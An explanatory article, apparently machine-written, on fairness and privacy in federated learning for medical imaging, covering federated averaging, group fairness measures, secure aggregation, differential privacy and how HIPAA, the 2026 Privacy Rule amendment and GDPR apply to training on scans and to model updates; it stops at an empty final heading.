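# Fairness and privacy in federated learning for medical imaging under HIPAA-style rules

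## What are federated learning, fairness and privacy in medical imaging?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay in several places. In medical imaging these places, called *sites*, are usually hospitals or health systems. Each site trains a copy of the model on its own X-rays, scans or photographs and sends the changed model, without the images, to a server that merges the copies. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the term at Google for work on mobile phones, because people's messages and photographs were too private or too bulky to collect in a data centre. Health-privacy laws also limit how hospitals share identifiable images. In the United States the law is chiefly the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated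 Learning* (Ellrott, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) points out that, for a rare disease, any single hospital may see too few patients to train an accurate model.

Supporters also hoped that federated learning would make models fairer. Topaloglu, Morrell and colleagues (2021), in *In the Pursuit of Privacy*, argued that a federation could reach underrepresented patients in scattered places, but warned that the material hospitals exchange may itself reveal sensitive information. Both points depend on what "fair" and "private" mean. A federation can treat hospitals equally but patients unequally, and the model it releases can reveal some of the images even if they never leave their hospitals.

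### One round of federated averaging

Most federations start from federated averaging, the method of McMahan and colleagues, which *Safeguarding biomedical AI*, a review of privacy technology in biomedicine, still treats as the baseline. A model in this setting is a long list of numbers, its parameters. Training repeats the following round many times:

1. The server, or *aggregator*, sends the current parameters to the sites.
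2. Each site trains on its own images. It works through them in small batches, and after each batch it shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the model's error, or *loss*. It may go through all its images several times.
3. Each site returns its new parameters. This is its *model update*.
4. The aggregator averages the updates, giving each site a weight in proportion to its number of images. The average is the starting point of the next round.

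In symbols, if site $k$ has $n_k$ of the $n$ images in the federation and returns the parameters $w_{t+1}^k$, the new shared model is

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k$$

Averaging two neural networks does not always produce a working network. McMahan and colleagues averaged two models for recognising handwritten digits, each trained on a different set of 600 images. The average was bad when the models had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same parameters, it had a lower loss on the full training set than either model alone. This is why each round of federated learning begins by sending every site the same model.

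Now take three sites with 8,000, 1,500 and 500 images, and follow a single parameter through one round. The returned values are invented.

| Site | Images | Weight | Value returned | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 8,000 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Middle | 1,500 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.09 |
| Small | 500 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| Shared model | 10,000 | 1.00 | | 0.54 |

Training at the small site moved the parameter to 1.00, and the shared model ends up at 0.54, close to the large site's value.

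Suppose that 400 of the small site's 500 images come from one group of patients, group Y, and that the other two sites together hold only 100 more. Most of what the model could learn about group Y then arrives in an update with a weight of 0.05. If a change to the model lowers the average loss at the large site by 0.01, raises it at the small site by 0.10, and makes no difference at the middle one, the overall loss changes by 0.80 × (−0.01) + 0.05 × 0.10 = −0.003. The change therefore counts as an improvement in training, even though the harm at the small site is ten times the gain at the large one. The overall loss would rise only if the harm were more than sixteen times the gain.

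Federation only partly causes this. If the hospitals could pool their images, 5% would still come from group Y, and ordinary training would still minimise the average loss over all 10,000. But engineers could then shuffle the images so that each batch mixed patients from all three hospitals, whereas in a federation each site trains for many steps on only its own patients. Ellrott and colleagues add that when each site sees a rare event only once or twice, nobody can combine those cases to correct the imbalance.

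Unequal site sizes are not always a handicap either. Kurian, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *Data Amount Heterogeneity Improves Performance in Federated Learning for Neuroimaging*, found that federations of one large site and several small ones performed better than federations of equal-sized sites. However, overall performance is a poor guide to performance for group Y. If accuracy for a group with 5% of the images fell by 20 percentage points, accuracy over all the images would fall by one percentage point.

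### How hospitals' images differ

Federated averaging is harder to trust because sites have different mixes of patients and image them differently. The technical literature describes such data as "non-IID", meaning not independent and identically distributed. For brain tumours, *A paradigm shift toward explainable and federated intelligence* lists differences in scanner make and magnetic field strength, scanning protocols, patient demographics, the mix of diseases and how experts annotate the images. Disease rates differ because hospitals do different work, so a cancer centre sees far more tumours per hundred scans than a screening clinic. Labels also differ because the people reading the images disagree. *Federated Learning in Endodontics*, on dental imaging, notes that readers of X-rays can disagree considerably even within one institution.

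Patient populations also differ between sites, often alongside other differences. In *FairFedMed*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) built a two-site test from two public chest X-ray collections, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, with 10,000 images from each. The CheXpert site has more White and more younger patients, while the MIMIC-CXR site has more Asian and more female patients. They sampled both so that 40.5% of images showed disease. Otherwise, a difference between groups might only have reflected a difference in disease rates.

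A mammography experiment suggests how much damage such differences can do. Its results are in AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the usual score for diagnostic models. These models give each image a number, higher for more suspicious images. AUC is the probability that a random image with disease gets a higher number than a random image without it. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.0.

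*Performance of federated versus centralized learning for mammography classification* (Ali, Müller and colleagues, 2026) used two public datasets to represent two hospitals. One site had 2,864 scanned film images of breast lesions, 41% of them malignant. The other had 16,370 digital images, 12% of them malignant. With federated averaging, one standard network (ResNet-50) reached an AUC of 0.95 on the digital images but only 0.62 on film. A model trained only on the film site's images reached 0.73, so on this measure the film site would have done better training alone.

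The cause was mostly the difference between film and digital images. When Ali and colleagues cut the digital set to about the size of the film set, performance on film improved modestly but stayed below the 0.70 scored by a model trained on pooled images. When they left out the digital images and split the film images between two sites, so that both sites had similar images, federated training reached 0.75. Film and digital images differ far more than most images do across sites today, and film mammography is now uncommon in wealthy countries. Ali and colleagues present this contrast as a stress test for the milder differences that remain between scanner manufacturers and protocols.

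### Measures of fairness between patient groups

A *group gap* is the difference in a performance measure between two groups of patients, such as women and men. If a model has an AUC of 0.90 for one group and 0.84 for another, the group gap in AUC is 0.06.

AUC measures only how well the model ranks patients. In a clinic, someone also has to choose a cut-off above which the model's score counts as a positive finding, and then patients can fall on the wrong side of it. The *underdiagnosis rate* is the share of patients with disease whom the model labels healthy:

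$$\text{underdiagnosis rate} = \frac{\text{patients with disease labelled healthy}}{\text{all patients with disease}}$$

*Equal opportunity* requires that patients with disease have the same chance of detection whichever group they belong to. That chance is one minus the underdiagnosis rate, so equal opportunity holds exactly when the groups' underdiagnosis rates are equal.

A model can have the same AUC in two groups and still violate equal opportunity. For example, it might rank patients equally well within each group, with an AUC of 0.90 in both, but shift all its scores for group Y down by 0.1. The shift doesn't change the ranking within group Y, so the gap in AUC is zero. But if both groups share one cut-off, more patients with disease in group Y fall below it and go undiagnosed. The mammography model had the opposite fault on film images, where it flagged too many lesions. At the standard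 cut-off it caught 86% of the malignant lesions, but only 42% of the lesions it flagged were malignant, compared with 39% if it had flagged every film image.

Gaps have a weakness as a target, because there are two ways to close them. A model with AUCs of 0.90 and 0.80 has a gap of 0.10. A worse model that scores 0.78 for both groups has no gap, and nobody is better off. *Worst-group performance* avoids this by looking only at the score of the group for which the model does worst, 0.80 in one case and 0.78 in the other. Papadaki, Martinez and colleagues (2022), in *Minimax Demographic Group Fairness in Federated Learning*, turn it into a training goal:

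$$\min_{h}\ \max_{a}\ r_a(h)$$

Here $r_a(h)$ is the expected loss of model $h$ for patients in group $a$, and the aim is to find the model that minimizes the largest group loss. Papadaki and colleagues prefer this goal for uses such as healthcare because it does not make the model worse for one group unless that helps another.

All these measures become unreliable when a group is small. If a test set contains 20 patients from group Y who have the disease, each missed patient raises the underdiagnosis rate by five percentage points. Ellrott and colleagues therefore advise reporting results for each site and each subgroup with confidence intervals.

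### Fair between hospitals, unfair between patients

Much of the federated learning literature instead uses "fairness" to mean similar performance at every site. *FL-MedSegBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that outline organs or lesions, is typical. It uses the Dice score, which measures the overlap between the model's outline and an expert's, and assesses fairness by how much that score varies between sites and how low it is at the worst site. A hospital deciding whether to join a federation has good reason to ask for these figures, but it may learn little about its patients from them.

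Suppose two hospitals each have 1,000 patients with the disease, 900 from group X and 100 from group Y. At both hospitals, the model detects the disease in 855 group X patients and 60 group Y patients. The detection rate is 91.5% at each site, so fairness between sites is perfect, but the underdiagnosis rate is 5% for group X and 40% for group Y.

Papadaki and colleagues worked out when fairness between sites also brings fairness between groups. A method that protects the worst site gives some sites more influence than others, and its effect on a group depends on how that group is spread across sites. In the example, both hospitals have the same 90-to-10 mix, so any reweighting of the hospitals still leaves group Y with 10% of the influence. If each group had its own hospital, weighting hospitals would amount to weighting groups, and the fairest model for sites would also be the fairest for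 groups. The three-site federation lies in between, because raising the small site's weight could raise group Y's share of the influence, but never above the 80% that the group has at that site.

The proof assumes that a group's images and diagnoses follow the same pattern at every hospital. The mammography results make that doubtful for imaging. A group whose main hospital has older equipment is at a disadvantage because of both its size and its images, and a gap measured across the whole federation will not show how much each contributes.

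### Three promises about privacy

People often describe federated learning as "privacy enhancing". According to *The limits of privacy enhancement in healthcare federated learning*, which examines this claim under European law and ethics, they mean that fewer people handle individual records and that attacks become harder. The phrase combines three promises, each of which relies on a different technique.

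In federated learning, the images stay at the site that holds them, so there is no need for a central archive that someone could steal or misuse. But in the basic version, the aggregator can read each site's update, which is computed from that site's images. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016) give an example from phone keyboards in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*. Some language models have parameters that change only when a particular word occurs in the training text, so anyone who inspects a user's update can tell which words that user typed.

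*Secure aggregation* is designed to hide each site's update from the aggregator, which needs only the sum of the updates. Each pair of sites agrees on a secret random number, which one site adds to its update and the other subtracts. These numbers hide the individual updates and cancel out in the sum.

In the table's example, the three sites' weighted values, in hundredths, are 40, 9 and 5. The sites keep only the last two digits of any result, so after 99 the count starts again at 0. In this example, the large and middle sites share the mask 70, the large and small sites share 25, and the middle and small sites share 60. The large site sends 40 + 70 + 25 = 135, which becomes 35. The middle site sends 9 − 70 + 60 = −1, which becomes 99. The small site sends 5 − 25 − 60 = −80, which becomes 20. Each number the aggregator receives is effectively random on its own. The aggregator adds 35, 99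 and 20 to get 154 and keeps the last two digits, 54, which gives the correct average of 0.54.

A protocol also has to handle a site that loses its connection halfway, because that site's masks would then remain in the total. Bonawitz and colleagues let the remaining participants reconstruct the missing masks together, and their design tolerates the loss of up to a third of the participants. Other projects use different cryptography for the same purpose. Kurian and colleagues describe sites that encrypt their parameters so that the aggregator can combine them without decrypting them.

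A sum of updates hides each contributor well among thousands of phones, but much less among a few hospitals. In a federation of two, either site can subtract its own update from the total to get the other's. In the three-site example, the large site supplies 80% of the weight, so the total of 0.54 is close to that site's private value of 0.50.

Secure aggregation also doesn't change what the finished model contains. *Protecting Model Updates in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning*, from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes input privacy, which protects what sites send during training, from output privacy, which protects people against what others can learn from the result. Trained models can leak whole images from their training data, according to the British Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Protecting trained models in privacy preserving federated learning* (2024). Membership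 inference attacks on a model reveal less, only whether a given person's record was in its training data.

### Differential privacy

*Differential privacy* is a guarantee that the finished model reveals little about any one person. The same British unit describes it as the strongest known form of output privacy. Its definition compares two training runs, one with a given person's record and one without it. If both would produce much the same models with much the same probabilities, nobody can learn much from the model about whether that person took part or what the record contained.

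The definition, as Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Privacy for Deep Learning in Medicine*, give it, covers a training procedure $M$ that includes some randomness and any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record. For every set $S$ of possible results,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\ \le\ e^{\varepsilon}\cdot\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

*Epsilon* ($\varepsilon$), the privacy budget, limits how many times more likely one record can make any result. For example, $S$ could be all the models that would lead an insurer to conclude that a certain patient was in the data. If this has a 1% chance of happening when the patient is absent, then, leaving delta aside, the patient's presence can raise the chance to at most 1.1% with an epsilon of 0.1, and to at most 2.7% with an epsilon of 1. At an epsilon of 8 the factor is almost 3,000, so the insurer's conclusion could become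 nearly certain. These are upper limits, and the actual leak may be far smaller. Dwork and Roth (2013), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, state that a smaller epsilon gives better privacy and less accurate results. No theorem determines the right value, and Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2016) call epsilon a parameter "chosen by policy" in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, the journal version of the 2006 paper that founded the field.

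*Delta* ($\delta$) is the probability with which the limit set by epsilon is allowed to fail. It needs to be very small, because a procedure that published each patient's full record with probability delta would satisfy the definition. With 10,000 patients and a delta of 1 in 10,000, that procedure would expose one patient on average.

The guarantee also depends on the *protected unit*, which is what counts as one record. If the unit is one image and a patient has ten, an epsilon of 1 per image can mean an epsilon of up to 10 for the patient. A federation may instead choose a patient or a whole site as its unit. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) is official US guidance for judging such claims.

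Some harms fall outside the definition of differential privacy. Dwork and colleagues imagine an observer who knows that a woman, Alice, smokes. If a study links smoking with lung disease, the observer can conclude that Alice is at high risk, whether or not she took part. Differential privacy does not count this as a breach, since the inference relies on a finding about smokers in general. Similarly, someone who already has a patient's scan can run a medical image model on it and learn the likely diagnosis, however small epsilon is.

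The usual procedure for training neural networks with differential privacy is DP-SGD, which limits each example's influence on a training step and adds random noise. Mohammadi and colleagues explain that in a federation, either the aggregator adds the noise after combining the updates or each site adds its own before sending. If the aggregator adds it, the sites must trust the aggregator with their raw updates. When each site instead adds enough noise to protect its update by itself, the total is more than is needed to protect the finished model. Secure aggregation can avoid this excess. *DisAgg* (2026) recommends combining it with differential privacy, so that each site adds only a share of the noise and the aggregator sees only the sum of the noisy updates.

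## What do HIPAA and similar laws let hospitals do with images?

Before a hospital uses secure aggregation or differential privacy to limit what others can learn from updates and models, it needs a legal basis for training on its patients' images. HIPAA applies to health insurers, nearly all hospitals and clinics, and the contractors that handle patient data for them. It regulates protected health information (PHI), meaning health information that identifies a patient or that someone could reasonably use to identify one. An X-ray in a hospital archive with a name and record number attached is PHI.

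HIPAA's Privacy Rule distinguishes a *use* of PHI inside the hospital from a *disclosure* to someone outside. Federated learning avoids disclosing the images, but analysing PHI inside the hospital is still a use. A hospital therefore needs a legal basis to train a model on its own X-rays, even if no data leaves it.

### Five routes to lawful training

Most federated projects count as research, which the federal health department, HHS, defines as systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". That definition covers most models that several hospitals build to share or publish. Four of the routes below are open to research, and the last is for a hospital's own operations.

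| Route | What the hospital needs | What may accompany the images |
|---|---|---|
| Patient authorisation | A signed form from each patient | Whatever the form describes |
| Waiver by a review board | The board's documented approval | The PHI that the board finds necessary |
| Limited data set | A data use agreement with the recipient | Dates, exact ages, towns and ZIP codes, but no names, record numbers or other direct identifiers |
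| De-identified data | A pass on one of HIPAA's two tests | Only details that meet the test |
| Health care operations | A purpose such as checking the quality of its own care | The minimum necessary for that purpose |

A research authorisation need not expire, and it can cover future studies if it describes them well enough that the patient would expect their images to be used in them. Clinical trial staff can ask for authorisation because they meet every participant. Getting it for an archive of 100,000 old X-rays would mean tracing every patient, and some have moved or died.

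Archive studies therefore often rely on a waiver. An institutional review board, which oversees research on people, or a privacy board can waive authorisation if it finds that the project meets three conditions set out in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. The project must pose no more than minimal risk to privacy, with plans to protect the identifiers and destroy them as early as possible, and written assurances against reuse. It must also be impracticable to carry out without the waiver, and impracticable to carry out without PHI.

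Federated training makes it easier for a board to find that a project poses minimal privacy risk, because the images stay at each hospital. But the board must also find that the research could not practicably be done without PHI, and federated training doesn't help with that. If de-identified images would train the model equally well, the board has little reason to grant a waiver. A project that depends on exact dates or ages has a better case.

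A limited data set is still PHI, but a hospital may give it to an outside researcher who signs a data use agreement. The researcher promises, among other things, to use safeguards, to report any improper use, and not to identify or contact the patients. According to HHS, hospitals may always use and disclose de-identified data for research without any of these permissions.

Under HIPAA, both routes would also let hospitals send images to a central archive, so federated learning is not the only legal way to combine hospitals' images in the United States. A project that could lawfully pool its images may still choose federation because the files are huge, the partners distrust each other, or a hospital's contracts forbid copying.

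Health care operations cover running the hospital, including quality assessment, as long as the main purpose is not to produce generalisable knowledge. A hospital could rely on this provision to tune a model to catch fractures its own radiologists miss, but would have trouble doing so for a model it planned to publish. Several hospitals can do quality assessment through one contractor. The Code of Federal Regulations (2018) defines "data aggregation" as a contractor combining PHI from several clients to analyse their operations. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2019), operations also include creating de-identified data or a limited data set, so a hospital needs no waiver to prepare either one.

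### The minimum necessary and the contracts

Even when a hospital has a legal basis to use or disclose PHI, the *minimum necessary* standard generally limits it to the PHI that the purpose reasonably requires. The eCFR's *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information* requires a hospital to identify which staff need access to which categories of PHI and to make reasonable efforts to limit their access accordingly. The hospital may not disclose an entire medical record unless it can justify disclosing all of it. The standard does not apply to uses that the patient has authorised.

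Training a chest X-ray model clearly requires images and diagnoses, but not names or psychiatric notes. The need for age, sex and race is less obvious, since a model can train without them. But if the study plan includes measuring gaps between groups, the researchers need those fields for a stated purpose. It helps to include that purpose in the application because, as HHS confirms, a hospital may reasonably rely on a board's waiver as evidence that a request is the minimum necessary.

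The contract a hospital needs depends on what the outside party does. A company that handles PHI on the hospital's behalf is a *business associate*, and the hospital must sign a business associate agreement with it. The agreement limits what the company may do with the PHI and requires it to protect the data and report breaches. A vendor that installs training software and can open the images when fixing the software would usually be a business associate, as would a firm the hospital pays to de-identify its archive. Receiving PHI for research does not by itself make an independent researcher a business associate. The authorisation, waiver or data use agreement governs that disclosure.

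The aggregator is harder to classify because it receives model updates and no images. It needs a business associate agreement to receive the updates if they are PHI and it works on the hospitals' behalf, but not if they aren't PHI. In its 2016 guidance on cloud computing, HHS treats a company that stores encrypted PHI as a business associate even if it has no key. By the same reasoning, an aggregator that receives only masked updates could still need an agreement.

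### Two tests for de-identified data

HIPAA has two tests for when health information is no longer PHI. Under the *Safe Harbor* test, the hospital must remove 18 types of identifier, including names, telephone numbers, record numbers, device serial numbers, biometric identifiers and full-face photographs. It must also have no actual knowledge that someone could use what remains to identify a patient.

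The other test is *expert determination*. A person with suitable statistical knowledge must conclude that the risk is "very small" that an anticipated recipient could identify a patient, alone or with other reasonably available information, and must document the analysis. The eCFR gives no number for "very small", and HHS declined to set one in its 2012 guidance on the two tests. Because the risk depends on the anticipated recipient, the expert may find it very small when the data go to one university under contract but too large when anyone can download them.

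Both tests suit spreadsheets better than images. Medical images are usually stored as DICOM files, which have a header with fields for the patient's name, birth date, hospital, scanner and many other details. Scanner manufacturers add private fields, and technicians sometimes type a name into a comment field. Software can reliably clear the standard fields, but someone has to check what the private and comment fields contain.

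Some identifiers are in the picture itself. Ultrasound machines often write the patient's name and the date into the pixels, and scanned films can include a paper label. Clearing the header does not remove this burned-in text. Hospitals use text-recognition software to find it and paint over it, but if the software misses a label, the patient's name can remain in the image.

The scan itself can also identify a patient, because a computer can rebuild the surface of the face from a scan of the head. Schwarz, Kremers and colleagues (2019), in *Identification of Anonymous MRI Research Participants with Face-Recognition Software*, photographed 84 volunteers who had undergone brain scans and used ordinary face-recognition software to match the photographs to faces rebuilt from the scans. The correct scan was the top match for 83% of the volunteers. Safe Harbor covers full-face photographs "and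 any comparable images", but does not specify whether a head scan is comparable. Researchers commonly remove or replace the face before sharing a scan, which protects the patient but makes the scan useless for studying the face or jaw.

Chest X-rays differ enough between people to work somewhat like fingerprints, even though they don't show a face. Packhäuser, Gündel and colleagues (2022), in *Deep learning-based patient re-identification is able to exploit the biometric nature of medical chest X-ray data*, trained a network to judge whether two X-rays came from the same person and reached an AUC of 0.994. To identify a patient this way, an attacker needs another X-ray of the patient labelled with their name. Few outsiders have one, but other hospitals, insurers and imaging companies may. An expert can consider who has such images when assessing the risk of re-identification, but the Safe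 Harbor checklist leaves no room for that judgement. It is also debatable whether an X-ray is itself a "biometric identifier" under Safe Harbor.

The hospital may attach a code to each patient's de-identified images if the code is not derived from information about the patient and the hospital does not share the key. The code can be a random number, but not a scrambled version of the medical record number. Such codes are useful in federated learning because they let a site tell which images belong to the same patient. Without that information, the site cannot make the patient the protected unit of differential privacy or prevent one patient's images from appearing in both the training set and the test set.

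### The patients whom Safe Harbor blurs

Safe Harbor treats patients differently if few people share their age or location. A hospital can keep a patient's age in years up to 89, but it must group older patients as "90 or older" and remove any date that would reveal their age. It can keep the first three digits of a postal (ZIP) code only if more than 20,000 people live in the area covered by all ZIP codes starting with those digits. Otherwise, it must replace the digits with 000. HHS's 2012 guidance lists 17 such three-digit areas, based on the 2000 census, including thinly populated parts of Wyoming, New Mexico and Nevada.

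An invented patient shows the effect. She is 93 and lives in Rawlins, Wyoming, in one of the areas on that list.

| Item | Hospital record | Limited data set | Safe Harbor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical record number | 4471902 | Removed | Removed |
| Age | 93 | 93 | 90 or older |
| Year of birth | 1931 | 1931 | Removed |
| Date of scan | 14 March 2025 | 14 March 2025 | 2025 |
| State | Wyoming | Wyoming | Wyoming |
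| ZIP code | 82301 | 82301 | 000 |
| Race | American Indian | American Indian | American Indian |
| Scanner serial number | 88-1046 | Removed | Removed |

A researcher with the Safe Harbor version cannot check whether the model does worse for patients aged 95 than for patients aged 90, or link this patient to figures on poverty and distance from care in her part of Wyoming. Patients in the least populated areas lose even the first three digits of their ZIP code. Most other patients keep those digits, but a three-digit area may include both rich and poor neighbourhoods, so Safe Harbor data are poorly suited to measuring gaps between neighbourhoods for anyone.

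Safe Harbor's list of 18 identifiers does not include race, sex, type of insurance or skin tone, so a hospital that deletes race "because of HIPAA" does more than Safe Harbor requires. However, the last item on the list is any other unique identifying characteristic, and the hospital must have no actual knowledge that a combination of details identifies someone. If the hospital knew that others could identify a patient because she was the state's only American Indian woman over 89 with a certain rare tumour, removing her name would not be enough.

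Expert determination can preserve more detail, but it can also disadvantage small groups more than large ones. Suppose a dataset contains 300 men of one race in their sixties with a common tumour, and three women of another race in their eighties with a rare one. Someone who knows that a relative is in the data, and knows the relative's sex, race, age and tumour type, has a 1 in 300 chance of guessing the right record if the relative is one of the men and a 1 in 3 chance if she is one of the women. To reduce the larger risk, an expert can merge age bands or racial categories, or leave the three women out, but each choice makes it harder to see how the model performs for them.

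A limited data set avoids most of this, as the table shows. Local training on PHI does too, because the site can use the exact age and address without any outsider seeing them. This is an advantage of federation for fairness, but only if the project has a legal basis for using PHI and the sites record these details.

### One federated project under the rules

For example, three hospitals might want to train a model to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays. A university would run the aggregator, and the partners would intend to publish the finished model.

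The university's researchers first ask whether they have enough patients in each group. HHS lets researchers look at PHI to prepare a study, without a waiver, if they state that the review is only for that purpose, that they need the PHI and that they will not remove any of it from the hospital. HHS also allows remote access with reasonable safeguards. The researchers can therefore count eligible patients by age, sex and race at each hospital before training a model.

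The partners then choose a legal basis. Health care operations is a poor fit because they plan to publish. De-identified images would be simplest under HIPAA, but the researchers want to keep exact ages for the oldest patients and exact dates, so they can separate X-rays taken before and after a patient's treatment. They therefore apply for a waiver of patient authorization. HIPAA lets all three hospitals rely on one board's documentation of the waiver, though a hospital may insist on its own review. Separate federal regulations on human research and state privacy laws may also apply.

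Each hospital next assembles its training set. The minimum necessary standard applies, so staff extract only X-rays, diagnoses, dates and the three demographic fields. If a university engineer logs in to repair the software and can see the images, the hospital has disclosed PHI to the university even though no file has moved, so the waiver has to cover that access.

Local training is a use of PHI, and the waiver covers it. HIPAA's Security Rule, which sets safeguards for electronic PHI, applies to both the hospital's training computer and the archive the X-rays came from. So far, the legal analysis would be much the same for a hospital that trained a model alone.

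If the hospital's update is PHI, sending it to the university is a disclosure, and patients have a right to an account of it. Otherwise, the hospital has disclosed nothing about its patients and owes them no account. The account must cover the six years before a patient's request. When a study under a waiver involves at least 50 records, HHS allows a simplified version in which the hospital can list the studies that may have included the patient's data, with the researchers' contact details.

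Publishing the finished model raises the same question with higher stakes, because the model then goes to members of the public who have made no promises, not just to the one university that has.

### Can a model update be PHI?

HHS's 2012 guidance on de-identification covers datasets and contains no rule for model parameters. Whether parameters are identifiable therefore depends on the general definition, under which health information is identifiable if there is a "reasonable basis to believe" that someone can use it to identify an individual.

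One argument against treating updates as PHI is that an update contains millions of numbers but no names, dates or diagnoses. Each number results from training on hundreds or thousands of images, so it resembles a statistic about the hospital's patients, such as their average length of stay, more than a record of any one patient. Nobody considers such an average to be PHI. On this view, updates easily satisfy Safe Harbor because they contain none of the identifiers it requires hospitals to remove.

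Under HHS's guidance, a hospital that knows of studies on re-identifying data does not, for that reason alone, have actual knowledge that someone could identify the patients in its own data. So a data protection officer who has read about attacks on models could still rely on Safe Harbor.

The argument for treating model updates as PHI is that data can be PHI whatever form it takes. A compressed image is also a list of numbers that means nothing to a reader, but it is PHI because a computer can turn it back into a picture. If someone can reconstruct a patient's X-ray from an update, the update contained the X-ray in the same sense. Veale, Binns and Edwards (2018) argued similarly in *Algorithms that Remember* that, under European law, models open to attacks that recover training data, or reveal who was in it, can resemble data that remain personal even with the names removed.

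These arguments differ as much in the updates they consider as in how they read the law. An update computed from 8,000 images and hidden in a sum with updates from twenty other sites is close to a statistic, while one computed from a single batch of four X-rays is close to the X-rays themselves. In the federation described in the previous section, the small hospital that cared for most of group Y would compute its update from far fewer patients than the large hospital, so it might have a weaker claim that its update is only a statistic. Experiments are needed to show how well attacks work in practice and which patients they affect.

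It is also unclear what counts as identifying someone. Membership inference tests whether a known person's record was in the training data, so it does not reveal whose record an anonymous one is. But if the model was trained only on patients with HIV, learning that a named person was among them reveals a diagnosis. It would be strange if a health-privacy law did not cover that disclosure, and an expert assessing the risk of identification would be wise to count it.

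Expert determination is a better test for models than Safe Harbor because it lets an expert consider evidence. The expert can attack the updates to test what can be recovered, and consider who will receive them. The expert can also take into account secure aggregation, differential privacy and a contract with the aggregator. The Safe Harbor checklist was written for records with fields, and a model can pass it while still containing recoverable images.

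Hospitals that are unsure whether model updates are PHI can treat every update as PHI, make sure that the waiver or a business associate agreement covers the aggregator, and keep the records needed for an accounting of disclosures. This mostly adds paperwork. They cannot do the same for a public model, because a hospital cannot make a contract with everyone who might download it. Unless every patient has authorised the release, the partners need good reason to conclude that the model is not PHI.

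### The 2026 amendment and the pending Security Rule

HHS published a large amendment to the Privacy Rule on 19 November 2026. It takes effect on 19 January 2027, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by Congress's auditors. Hospitals have until July 2027 to comply. HHS proposed the amendment in January 2021. Its stated aims are to make it easier for patients to obtain their records and for organisations to coordinate care.

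*HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule* (Pennic, 2026) and *HHS Just Halved the Wait for Your Medical Records* (Gayed, 2026) describe the main changes. Hospitals must answer patients' requests for their own records within 15 days instead of 30. They may disclose PHI to social services and community organisations to coordinate an individual patient's care. They no longer have to ask patients to sign to confirm that they received the privacy notice. None of the changes they describe alters the research routes or the two de-identification tests.

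The amendment's definition of an electronic health record includes imaging data, as Pennic notes. This matters to patients who want copies of their scans but gives researchers no new access. The 2021 proposal included an exception to the minimum necessary standard for care coordination, which the law firm Foley & Lardner described at the time. An exception for coordinating one person's care would not help a hospital that wants to train a model on thousands of people. The new permission to share patient information with social services has the same limit.

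HHS has proposed stricter Security Rule requirements for electronic PHI, including encryption and multi-factor authentication with few exceptions. These are still proposals, although many web pages describe them as final. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026), reports that the date for final action has moved to July 2027 and suspects that HHS will adopt only some of the proposals, probably the less controversial ones. A federation starting now must meet the existing Security Rule, under which hospitals assess their own risks and choose safeguards to match. If model updates count as PHI, the rule also covers them in transit and at the aggregator.

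### How European law differs

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers all kinds of personal data, whoever holds them. Health data and data on racial or ethnic origin both belong to its "special categories". Local training counts as processing under the GDPR, just as it counts as a use under HIPAA. To train on either kind of data, a hospital therefore needs both a general legal basis and one of the exceptions for special categories, such as explicit consent or scientific research under suitable safeguards. Race is thus more sensitive under the GDPR than under HIPAA's de-identification rules, whose checklist of identifiers does not include it.

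The GDPR has no equivalent of Safe Harbor. Data are anonymous only if nobody can identify the person by means "reasonably likely to be used", given the cost, time and available technology. Data with a code in place of the name usually remain personal data for the hospital that keeps the key. American images that pass Safe Harbor can therefore still be personal data under European law.

European regulators have also considered whether models themselves contain personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that large language models do not store personal data, because training breaks text into fragments and turns them into statistical relationships. But in December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together national regulators, concluded in its Opinion 28/2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous and that regulators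 must decide case by case.

The Board's test requires an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, or obtain such data through queries, on purpose or by accident. Developers should have evidence of this, including tests against known attacks. The likelihood must be insignificant for every person in the data, so a low average risk would not suffice if patients from a small group were much easier to expose.

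This is stricter than HIPAA's expert determination in one respect, because the HIPAA expert considers an anticipated recipient, while the Board considers anyone who might reasonably try, including people who obtain the model without permission. The EU's Court of Justice has since given more weight to the recipient's position. In September 2025 it held in *EDPS v SRB* that coded data can be personal data for the organisation that holds the key but not for a recipient with no reasonable means of identifying anyone. An aggregator might argue that model updates are likewise not personal data in its hands. It would have to show that it could not reconstruct the images by attacking the updates, and a contractual promise not to try would not show this.

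HIPAA allows hospitals to share data for research but doesn't require them to. The European Health Data Space, a regulation in force since March 2025, will require most EU hospitals to make records available for approved purposes, including research and training algorithms. Most of these rules apply from March 2029. Researchers will apply to a national body for a permit and then work on the data in a secure computing environment. Patients can opt out without giving a reason, although countries may provide for exceptions.

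Researchers may take only non-personal data out of that environment. A model trained inside it can leave only if it counts as non-personal, so whether anyone can use the model outside it depends on the answer to the Board's question about anonymity.

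## Which patients does a hospital federation bring in?

American law lets most hospitals join a federation, but it does not determine which ones do. The shared model learns only from patients at the hospitals that join, so whether it learns from underrepresented patients depends on which hospitals those are.

### Whom chest X-ray models miss

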